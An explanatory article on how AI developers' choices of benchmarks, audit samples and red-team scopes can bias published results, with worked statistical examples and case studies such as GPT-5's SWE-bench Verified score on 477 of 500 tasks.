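# How a developer's choice of evaluation sets, audit samples and red-team scopes can bias reported results

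## What does a developer decide when it decides what to test?

Companies that build AI systems test them, publish some of the results and use those results to sell the systems. The tests range from exam questions and programming problems to checks for discrimination and attempts by hired experts to make a system misbehave. No company can run every relevant test, because a general-purpose chatbot can write software, answer medical questions and help a criminal draft a fraudulent email, and each of these uses could be tested with thousands of items. The people who choose which tests count often work for the company that built the system.

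The candidate pool is all the tests, data or risk areas that an evaluator could reasonably use. A partition divides that pool into what counts towards the published result and what does not, and the selector is the party that chooses the partition. Favourable selection occurs when the partition gives the selector a better result than the whole pool would. It can be unintentional, and it can occur even when every published number is accurate.

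### Evaluation sets, audit samples and red-team scopes

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. An evaluation set is the tasks or benchmarks behind a reported score, and it can be several benchmarks, a single one, or part of one. A company announcing a new model normally chooses the evaluation set itself. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that eleven developers featured in their announcements of 139 releases during 2025. They think the featured benchmarks are unlikely to match the developers' full internal testing, and call them "a curated subset".

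The tests a developer chooses may cover only a small part of the risk they are meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists the bias tests in recent commercial releases. The only one reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was BBQ, a set of questions that probe for social stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.6 was reported with BBQ and one other test. Readers can seldom compare a published result with one from another party. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

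An audit sample is the set of records of a system's decisions that an auditor examines. The idea comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, defines audit sampling in *AS 2315* as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in an account to judge the whole. The standard says every item should have a chance of being selected, and warns that an auditor who samples the recorded items cannot discover what the company left out of the records.

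That warning matters for audits of AI systems, because the company under audit often holds the records. New York City employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an example in which the tool's vendor collects records from several employers and gives them to an independent auditor. In the example, the tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), an impact ratio of 0.979 for women. The auditor cannot have a financial tie to the vendor but still depends on it for the data. The calculation also omits 250 people whose sex or ethnicity was not recorded, and the employer must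 publish that number with the results.

A red team is a group that searches a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. The red-team scope is the set of risks the group examines and the system versions, access, tools and time it gets. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI sets this scope. Staff choose which areas to prioritise, recruit testers to match, decide which version of the model the testers can use, and write the instructions. Internal teams generally choose the first areas because they know how the model was built and have seen its early results. Outside experts may then narrow or widen the list. The priorities for the language model GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while misinformation and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E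 3.

Red teams mostly produce a list of failures instead of a score, but the choice of what to test has the same effect, since a failure in an area that nobody examined cannot appear on the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, cautions that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. Results can change with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools that the model can use. The field has no agreed standard for the scope of an exercise, as *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out, so whoever sets the scope has a lot of discretion. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) also criticises in-house teams for favouring the developer's own categories of harm over those that users might name.

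### Ten task families, two equal models

Suppose models A and B are tested on ten families of tasks, such as algebra, translation and web programming, and scored out of 100 on each.

| Family | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 60 |

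The models tie at 60 over the whole pool. A's developer publishes results only for families 1 to 5, where A leads by 70 to 50. B's developer could publish results only for families 6 to 10 and report the same lead for B. Every number in both announcements would be true, and anyone who reran the published tests would get the same scores.

There are 252 ways to choose five families out of ten. A wins in 114 of them, B wins in 114, and they tie in 24. A's developer therefore has many winning choices and need not use the most flattering one. Something similar happens on real leaderboards. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) got six different winners from one group of models, depending on which four of eight language tasks they counted.

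The tie at 60 also depends on the judgement that all ten families belong in the pool and matter equally. A customer who only needs help with family 1 should buy model A, so a developer with such customers has a good reason to report family 1.

### Honest narrowing, cherry-picking and training on the test

Evaluators leave tests out for many good reasons. Some tests cost too much to run, and some have broken grading software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, advises testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to consider labour and computing costs and whether a benchmark works with a range of systems. It also advises against benchmarks so easy or so hard that they no longer distinguish between models. Evaluators may also leave out a test because others are more relevant. *Guidelines for Empirical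 Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends the benchmarks most specific to the context. Researchers who alter a benchmark should explain the change and, where feasible, report results on both versions.

A developer can choose tests for good reasons and still end up with a lopsided set. According to the International Network's guidance, evaluators who decide to grade answers automatically are drawn towards skills that a machine can score easily. If families 1 to 5 happened to be the ones with automatic grading, the developer could publish A's lead of 70 to 50 as a result of favourable selection, even though nobody had looked at a score before choosing the families.

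Cherry-picking is favourable selection by someone who has already seen the results. A developer that commits to five families in advance takes a risk, because as many partitions count against it as for it. If it sees the results first, it can pick one of the 114 partitions in which it wins. The published table may be the same either way, so readers need to know when the developer chose. One remedy is preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plan before they collect data. The International Network treats this as best practice.

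An evaluator can bias a result by choosing favorable settings as well as favorable tests, for example by trying many prompts on a benchmark and reporting the score from whichever worked best. To prevent this, the guidance recommends splitting a benchmark's items into three parts: a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. Nobody looks at the last part until the tuning is over. (The guidance uses "evaluation set" only for that part, a narrower use than the one here.) It calls tuning on the items that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

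Training on the test is a different problem. Baack and colleagues describe data contamination as a model having seen a benchmark's contents during training, which lets it memorise them. Contamination inflates the score on the affected test itself. Suppose A had trained on the answers to family 10, raising its score there from 40 to 75 without improving the underlying skill. Its average over all ten families would rise to 63.5. An examiner could expose the problem by writing new questions for family 10, on which A would score about 40 again. New questions for families 1 to 5 would reveal no problem with A's original lead of 70 to 50, because A really is better at those tasks.

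In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a testing programme that withholds its test data from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the purpose is to prevent test data from leaking into training. This secrecy protects each score from such leaks, but it would not on its own stop a company from advertising only the secret tests on which its model did well.

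### What a score estimates

People read a test score as evidence of performance beyond the test. NIST's 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ in generalized accuracy.

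Buyers usually want to know how a model will affect their own work, which is even further removed from the tests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed software developers who switched to newer models and found that they did not complete more work, even though the newer models scored higher on coding benchmarks. One explanation it offers is that the benchmarks did not represent real work; another is that the older model could already do most of what people asked of it.

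To get from the questions in a test to the wider universe, a statistician needs to know how the questions got there. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the supposition that someone drew them at random from an infinite pool that nobody sees. Under that supposition the average score in the sample equals the average in the pool, give or take an error of predictable size. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that miss, is

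√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

where *s* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. A model that gets 60% of 400 questions right has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 65%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Random sampling favours neither model, and anyone can calculate how often its result will be off by a given amount. A particular sample may still be unrepresentative. If a lottery picked five of the ten families, A would lead by ten points or more in 36 of the 252 possible draws, or one in seven, and B would do so equally often.

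Neither assurance holds when a developer picks the sample, although the formula can still be calculated. If families 1 to 5 contained 1,000 questions each, the formula would put A's score at 70%, plus or minus 1.3 points. A's average over the whole pool is 60%, far outside that interval, and adding more questions from the same five families would only narrow the interval. Miller also gives a correction for questions that come in related groups, which made the standard error on one reading benchmark about three times as large. The correction would widen A's interval but leave its centre at 70%.

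The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. For A's announcement, the statistical model could be a random draw of five of the ten families. Only two of the 252 possible draws give A a 20-point lead. Both contain families 1 to 4, plus either family 5 or family 6, on which the models tie. The p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

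So a random draw would very rarely have produced the lead that A's developer published. But 0.8% is not the probability that the choice was innocent, because a company that sells programming tools and reports the five programming families for that reason would get the same p-value as one that searched all 252 combinations. The p-value also depends on which ten families are in the pool.

AI evaluators more often use p-values to test whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would explain. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Such a test takes the evaluation set as given, so it cannot show whether somebody chose the set to suit a model.

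Choosing what to test is like drawing electoral districts. The same votes can give a party different numbers of seats under different boundaries, so whoever draws the map can change the outcome. Similarly, A's developer turned a tie into a 20-point lead without altering any scores.

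## How far can the choice of tests alone move a result?

A new method that is, on average, no better than the old one will still beat it on some datasets, because each method suits some data better than others and because chance affects every score. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, calculated how often a developer could report a "significant" improvement for such a method by choosing which datasets to include.

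Their model treats the gain on each dataset (the new method's score minus the old one's) as a draw from a normal distribution, which is centred on zero if the new method is no better. The developer sees the gains on all *N* datasets and then chooses which to publish. Readers assume that the published datasets are a fair sample, run a standard test, and accept the improvement if the p-value is no higher than a threshold *α*, usually 0.05.

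### One dataset out of many

The calculation is short if the developer publishes a single dataset. Each dataset has a probability *α* of showing a significant gain by chance, and so a probability 1 − *α* of not showing one. If the results are independent, all *N* datasets fail with probability (1 − *α*)ᴺ. The developer therefore finds at least one publishable gain with probability

1 − (1 − *α*)ᴺ

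If a developer tests for a difference that doesn't exist, using a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% with one dataset, 40% with ten independent datasets and 64% with twenty. A stricter threshold of 0.005 lowers the chance for twenty datasets to below 10%, but it is 64% again with about 205 datasets. Statisticians can correct a p-value for this kind of search or repeat the comparison on fresh data, but a reader who sees only the published dataset does not know how many others the developer tried.

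### Publishing half of the datasets

Komiyama and Maehara prove that demanding results on many datasets, an obvious remedy, can make it easier to support a false claim. Suppose a developer tests a useless new method on 40 datasets and publishes only the 20 best results. The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, so the method appears to have a gain of that size. If the 20 datasets had been drawn at random, the standard error of their average would be 1/√20, or 0.22 standard deviations. The apparent gain is about 3.5 times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

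The same model gives these typical results for a developer who always publishes the better half:

| Datasets available | Datasets published | Average apparent gain, in standard deviations | p-value at that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.79 | 0.00000001 |

The apparent gain hardly changes from row to row, because it comes from discarding the worse half of the results. The standard error shrinks as the number of published datasets grows, so the same false gain looks more certain. Even leaving out only the worst 10 of 40 datasets produces an average gain of about 0.4 standard deviations and a p-value of about 0.01.

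Komiyama and Maehara's theorem covers developers who publish less than half of the datasets. For a developer who publishes 40%, its guarantee applies only if that amounts to at least about 2,400 datasets, though the table shows that far fewer are enough in a typical case.

A developer whose model is actually worse can benefit in the same way. Publishing only the half of the tests that most favor one model raises its average lead over another by about 0.8 standard deviations of the gap between them across tests. Models A and B tied at 60 over ten task families, but the gaps between them ranged from +40 to −40 points, with a standard deviation of 24.5. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about 20 points, which is the lead that A's developer published. If A had scored 10 points lower in every family, its best five families relative to B would still have shown it 10 points ahead. If it had scored more than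 20 points lower in every family, no choice of five families could have put it ahead.

Some pools of tests leave more room for favourable selection than others. The choice of tests barely matters if one model beats another by a similar margin on every test, but if each model does better on different tests, the choice can determine which one scores higher overall.

### The best of several noisy results

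A developer can also exploit luck alone, by repeating one measurement and publishing the highest score. If the scores vary around the true value with standard deviation *σ*, and follow a bell curve, the best of *N* independent scores exceeds the true value on average by

*σ* × ∫ *x* · *N* · *φ*(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*x*

where *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at *x*, Φ is the share of the curve below *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. For ten scores the integral is 1.54. For a model with a true accuracy of 60% and the standard error of 2.4 points that comes with 400 questions, the best of ten such tests would show nearly 64% on average. A company that privately tries several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, can collect the same bonus by publishing only the best.

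The bonus is smaller when the results rise and fall together. If every pair of results has a correlation *r*, the formula's answer is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect on 2,047 real datasets in which an algorithm has to sort cases into two classes. It used AUC, the probability that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Many algorithms make random choices during training, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Changing the seed gives a slightly different model and score, even though the method is the same.

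In one experiment on 1,965 of the datasets, Roth compared the best score over several seeds with the average score. The table shows the results for random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, alongside the prediction from the formula.

| Seeds tried | Expected bonus, in standard deviations | Random forest's measured bonus, in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.016 |
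| 25 | 1.97 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.026 |

The two columns grow at almost the same rate. Going from 10 to 100 seeds should raise the bonus by 63%, and the measured bonus rose by about that much. Logistic regression, a simpler method whose training gives the same result with every seed, gained nothing from trying more. In a separate experiment in the same study, picking the best of ten seeds gave a bonus of 0.045, nearly three times the random forest's 0.016. Quoting 0.045 for random forests would therefore overstate the effect.

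These bonuses depend on how much data there is. When Roth varied the size of the datasets, the bonus from ten seeds fell from 0.137 with 50 rows of data to 0.059 with 2,000 rows. With 10,000 rows, on a smaller group of large datasets, it was only 0.005. Choosing the best of several model configurations by their test scores was different. That bonus was still 0.039 at 10,000 rows, and Roth attributes about 90% of it to real differences between the algorithms. (The split assumes that seeds differ only by luck, which the study did not check separately.)

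A developer who chooses the tests can usually benefit from both luck and real differences between the tests. More data removes only the benefit that comes from luck.

When a dataset is very small, the random choice of test examples can change the verdict on a method. Anastasopoulos and Whitford (2019) trained a classifier to pick out tweets about a government agency's moral reputation, using a random 140 of their 200 labelled tweets, and tested it on the other 60. They reported a precision of 86.7%, meaning that 86.7% of the tweets it picked out were about that subject. In *Small data problems in political research*, de Vos and Verberne (2021) reproduced the figure, then repeated the training and testing with 1,000 random splits of the same tweets. Precision ranged from 30% to 100%, with an average of 67%, and only six splits matched or beat the published figure. De Vos and Verberne criticise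 the small dataset and do not accuse anyone of searching for a good split. But a researcher who wanted such a figure could expect to find one after trying about 170 splits, which a computer can do quickly.

A developer can also choose the scoring measure. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets under six common measures, including AUC and accuracy. On 31 of the datasets, the winner depended on the measure.

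### Experiments with deliberate cherry-picking

Three groups of researchers have deliberately chosen datasets to see how they could change a method's apparent performance. Komiyama and Maehara collected 66 datasets and compared logistic regression with gradient boosted trees, a stronger method that builds many decision trees in sequence. They scored each method on a scale from 0, for always guessing the most common class, to 1, for being right every time. Over all 66 datasets, logistic regression trailed by an average of 0.13. They then reported only the five datasets on which it had done best relative to boosted trees. On those five, logistic regression came out ahead in the standard test, with a p-value of about 0.0026. Selecting five to ten datasets this way gave much the same result.

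Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, went further and promoted a method they had designed to be useless. They maintain a public collection of time series, such as heartbeats and sensor readings, that researchers use to compare classification methods. A standard baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar known series. Their "novel" method did the same after discarding the first quarter of every series. In their mock research report, it beat the baseline on 20 out of 20 datasets, cutting the error rate by 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. If each comparison had been a coin toss, the chance of 20 wins in a row would have been about one in a million.

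The archive held 85 datasets at the time. The method improved the error rate by at least one percentage point on 19 of them, and tied or lost on the other 66. Its accuracy was 23 points worse on one set of medical images. The mock report contained every clear win and one marginal one, and all its numbers were true. Dau and colleagues concede that a reader of a full paper would have found this method suspiciously simple. They argue that many methods that are more sophisticated would sound plausible and still show the same pattern, doing a little better on a few datasets and much worse on most.

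Each of these experiments promoted one method. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) asked how many methods in a field could benefit from the choice of datasets. They tested thirteen forecasting methods, seven classical statistical ones and six based on neural networks, on thirteen datasets of the kind commonly used in forecasting papers. (Their table lists fourteen series collections because it divides some datasets by frequency.) For each method, they searched for the combination of datasets that gave it the best rank.

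With four datasets, reportedly the number most studies report, six of the thirteen methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could finish in the top three, depending on which datasets were chosen. With three datasets, seven (54%) could come first and twelve (92%) could finish in the top three. Going from three to six datasets reduced the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best by about 40%. It did much less to prevent claims of a top-three place, since ten methods (77%) could still reach the top three on some choice of six.

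Some methods depended much more than others on the choice of datasets. Two of the neural methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, and someone choosing the datasets could present Informer as the winner on up to five and TCN on up to six. ETS, a classical method, was among the best overall and much steadier. An author therefore has more to gain from choosing the datasets when promoting a method with erratic results than when promoting one that does fairly well everywhere.

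All three experiments measure what a selector could achieve after seeing every result. They show that coming first on each of several public datasets, even with correct figures and a tiny p-value, is weak evidence when the winner's developer picked the datasets. They do not measure how often researchers or companies select datasets this way, so 46% is not an estimate of how many published winners are false.

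### When a small set of tests is safe

Other researchers have studied small sets of tests for the opposite reason, to save money without changing the conclusion. Testing an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, is expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one run through 50 programming tasks typically costs $163. If a small set gave the same ranking as the full one, evaluators could skip most of the tests.

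These studies compare rankings with two measures. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's tau uses the same scale but is based on how many pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are.

A small set of tests can closely reproduce the ranking from a much larger one. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) studied 35 classification methods on 112 time-series datasets. They chose datasets by features such as size and the shape of the series, without looking at how the methods had performed. One of their procedures starts with the dataset furthest from the average and keeps adding the one least like those already chosen. With their best procedure, the ranking from five datasets had a Spearman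 correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking.

Five datasets is barely more than the four with which Roque and colleagues could make almost half of their methods look best. The fields differ somewhat (one group studied classification and the other forecasting), but the groups also chose datasets differently. Gusev and Zaytsev looked for variety, whereas Roque and colleagues looked for datasets that suited a particular method. Using few datasets gives whoever chooses them an opportunity to mislead, but choosing by a rule that ignores the results removes much of that opportunity.

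With 35 methods, a correlation of 0.95 still corresponds to a typical shift of about three places, enough to drop the true winner to fourth. That correlation was also the best procedure's result. Gusev and Zaytsev calculated how many datasets each procedure needed for a correlation of at least 0.90. For time series, the median across procedures was 5 datasets on average, but 11 when allowing for an unlucky draw. For language tasks, the median allowing for an unlucky draw was 12. For recommender systems, which suggest products or films, no procedure met this stricter standard with 20 datasets or fewer, out of only 30 in total. Choosing datasets by their features hardly helped there, probably because the available descriptions were poor predictors of which methods would do well.

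For AI agents, Ndzomga recommends keeping the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. These tasks separate the agents best. In a common statistical model of testing, the information a task provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of solving it, so it is largest when *p* is one half. Across seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Rankings based on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full rankings, and the lowest correlation was 0.87.

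Random subsets of the same size were less reliable. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, random draws of about 86 tasks out of 300 gave correlations from 0.54 to 0.96. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a text command line, draws of about 39 tasks out of 89 all gave at least 0.96. One difference is that agents' results on Terminal-Bench are much more alike from task to task, so the choice of tasks matters less.

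Requiring the same number of tests from every subject can also limit how far selection moves a result, because it leaves the selector much less freedom than being able to drop a subject altogether. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a benchmark with eight dimensions, including resisting unsafe pressure and reporting misconduct. Its short version takes five tasks from each dimension and needs 17% of the runs. The 24 entries on its leaderboard kept nearly the same order, with a tau of 0.95, and any equally balanced choice of 40 tasks preserved most of that order.

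Shortening a test this way changes rankings less than it changes scores. When Ndzomga used small sets to predict agents' full scores, the share of the variation that the predictions explained fell from 90% to 54% in the hardest trial, while the correlation between rankings stayed at 0.90 or above. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, 50 of the 295 tasks preserved 91.7% of the comparisons between pairs of models on speed and performance. But with 32 tasks, the estimated scores missed the full scores by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on how the researchers chose the tasks. One method based on a statistical theory of testing did worse than drawing tasks at random.

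A change of tests can also leave most of a ranking intact but change which system comes first, the position companies advertise. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 language models by their average on six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ordered the models almost identically. Removing MMLU-Pro left about 97% of pairs of models in the same order, as that overlap would suggest, but the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 ranks. When Sha and Zhao kept all six benchmarks but weighted them randomly, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. Across every possible set of four benchmarks, the share of pairs that kept their order ranged from about 88% to about 97%.

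Some collections of tests are too varied for any short list to represent every use. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, the language model Mistral Small 3.1 ranked first at summarising some collections of documents and 27th at others. An office that summarises one kind of document would learn little from a ranking based on another. Changing the tests can also move individual scores while leaving the overall ranking roughly intact. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the mix of questions in a test and found that each model's accuracy shifted by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean, and that some pairs of models swapped order.

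A small set is therefore reasonably safe for roughly ranking many systems, if a fixed rule chooses the tasks without regard to the new system's results and the tasks cover the different parts of the benchmark. It is not safe for ranking systems with similar scores or for stating how capable a system is. Ndzomga also advises against the 30–70% rule when fewer than a tenth of the tasks fall within that range, as in a science programming benchmark where only four did. A set can also go out of date, since tasks that separated last year's agents may be easy for this year's. Ndzomga suggests running the full benchmark periodically and choosing new tasks if the correlation drops below 0.75.

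Choosing tests at random doesn't prevent bias if the developer can try several small sets and publish only one. In the *cua-speedrun* experiment, scores on random sets of 32 tasks differed from the full-set score by about 6 points on average. If those errors roughly follow a bell curve around zero, the best of ten random sets would overstate an agent's score by about 11 points.

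## Which results do AI developers publish, and which do they leave out?

To show that a developer reported results selectively, an outsider has to know that it left some out. Showing that the selection favoured the developer also requires the missing scores, or at least limits on what they could have been. Evidence of intent is even rarer, because it depends on what people inside the company knew and why they made their choices. Developers seldom publish the missing scores, but in a few cases outsiders can work out part of the answer.

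### Benchmarks in product announcements

Developers' announcements have few tests in common. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted in 139 releases, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. A buyer comparing two models will often find that the developers chose different tests. When only one developer reports a test, readers can't tell from the announcements whether a rival would score higher.

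Developers also write some of the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models, and OpenAI featured ten of its own. Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others presented it as a test of reasoning or of work with software tools.

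These figures show that developers select which results to publish, but not that the selection is biased. Some of the variety has ordinary causes. The releases include image, audio and video generators, which need different tests from chatbots. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks featured in 2025 came out that year, and one released in the autumn could not have appeared in a spring announcement. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or resistance to attack, but developers usually report such tests in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, and Baack and colleagues did not count those.

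The larger obstacle is that nobody outside the companies has the unpublished results. Suppose a developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes eight, with an average score of 80. If the other twelve also average 80, the published average is representative. If they average 50, the average across all 20 is 62, and the published average is 18 points too high. The eight published scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't use them to tell which case is true.

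OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 allows a partial check, because the company featured one result prominently and printed the related ones further down. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) opens with a score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, which tests whether a model can handle customer service requests using software tools. The detailed results at the end of the announcement cover all three parts of the benchmark and include o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

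| Part of τ²-bench | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-5's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 62.6% | 64.8% | −2.2 |
| Retail | 81.1% | 80.2% | 0.9 |
| Telecom | 96.7% | 58.2% | 38.5 |
| Average | 80.1% | 67.7% | 12.4 |

GPT-5's lead over o3 is about three times as large on telecom, the featured part, as it is in the average, so the headline is a case of favourable selection. The case is mild because OpenAI disclosed everything a reader needs to notice it. The company also had a reason to feature telecom apart from the high score, because that part was only two months old and its creators had found no model that scored above 49%. OpenAI had the other results when it wrote the headline, but the announcement does not show how much they influenced the choice.

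### The 23 missing programming tasks

The same announcement reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, then one of the most closely watched programming benchmarks. The benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model edits the project's code, and hidden automated tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI counted only 477 of the tasks. In a note it explained that the solutions to the other 23 did not run reliably on its computers, and it listed all 23 by name. GPT-5's score on the full benchmark would have been

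(477 × 0.749 + *k*) / 500

where *k* is the number of missing tasks it would have solved. If it had failed all 23, the score would have been about 71.5%. If it had solved them all, the score would have been about 76%. The omission raised the score unless GPT-5 would have solved at least 18 of them, because only then would it have done as well on the missing tasks as on the rest.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks. That score lies between the two limits for GPT-5, which would have had to solve about 15 of the 23 missing tasks to match it. OpenAI's apparent lead of 0.4 points therefore depended on the tasks it had left out. Even on all 500 tasks, a gap that small would not have shown which model was better, because a score near 75% has a standard error of about two points.

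In September 2025, OpenAI fixed the technical problem that had kept 23 tasks out of its results. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) states that the company had "historically" used 477 tasks and would now report all 500. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reports that GPT-5 scored 72.8% on all 500, which is 364 tasks. If GPT-5 did as well as before on the original 477, it solved only about seven of the 23 that OpenAI had left out.

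The 2.1-point drop is consistent with the missing tasks being harder for the model, but the two runs may have differed in other ways. At launch, OpenAI had given GPT-5 a short prompt urging it to check its solutions thoroughly, and noted that the same prompt had not helped o3. A different prompt or different editing tools in September could explain some of the drop.

There is good evidence that nobody chose the 23 tasks to suit GPT-5. OpenAI had already left out 23 tasks when it announced an earlier model, GPT-4.1, and had given the same kind of technical reason. In that announcement, it also said that counting the missing tasks as failures would lower the score from 54.6% to 52.1%. It did not give the equivalent figure for GPT-5, which would have put the new model behind Claude Opus 4.1. Readers could have calculated it from the published note, but most people who saw 74.9% in a headline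 would not have done so.

Other testers have had trouble with the same benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks for reasons such as needing a network connection or conflicting software versions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also records that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

Epoch AI estimated that leaving out 16 tasks could add at most 3.2 points to a model's score, if the model solved every other task and none of the 16. The likely effect is much smaller, because at least one system had solved 11 of the 16 on a public leaderboard that used the full benchmark. Epoch AI could measure the effect for GPT-5 mini because another tester had results for all 500 tasks. The model scored 59.9% on that leaderboard and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. For OpenAI's 23 tasks, selection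 certainly occurred and probably favoured the company, but the documents contain no sign that anyone intended that advantage.

### Repairing and retiring a benchmark

A developer can influence a benchmark's contents before anyone reports a score on it. OpenAI, for example, organised the review that produced SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of the older benchmark SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task for an unclear description and for tests that would reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three found a serious flaw.

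This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500. The best result for its model GPT-4o, using a publicly available scaffold, rose from 16% on the old benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. (A scaffold is the software that lets a model open files, edit them and run commands.)

Part of the rise in GPT-4o's scores could have come from removing difficult tasks. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of those in the new set. But the scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed tasks that were impossible to pass.

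In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter accepts that the changes addressed real problems but suspects that, of the many ways to fix them, OpenAI chose the one that best suited its own models. He offers no comparison to support this. The changes would put OpenAI ahead of its rivals only if the rivals had done relatively well on the discarded tasks, not if everyone's scores simply rose. OpenAI published its reviewers' ratings for all 1,699 tasks, so an outsider could test this by applying a more lenient rule, running several companies' models and checking whether their order changed.

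Reiter also points to Alejandro Cuadron, a researcher who tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than the company had. A different scaffold can produce a gap like that. On a smaller version of the benchmark, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with one scaffold and 28.3% with another. That 25.6-point difference is more than five times the 4.6 points that the 23 missing tasks could account for.

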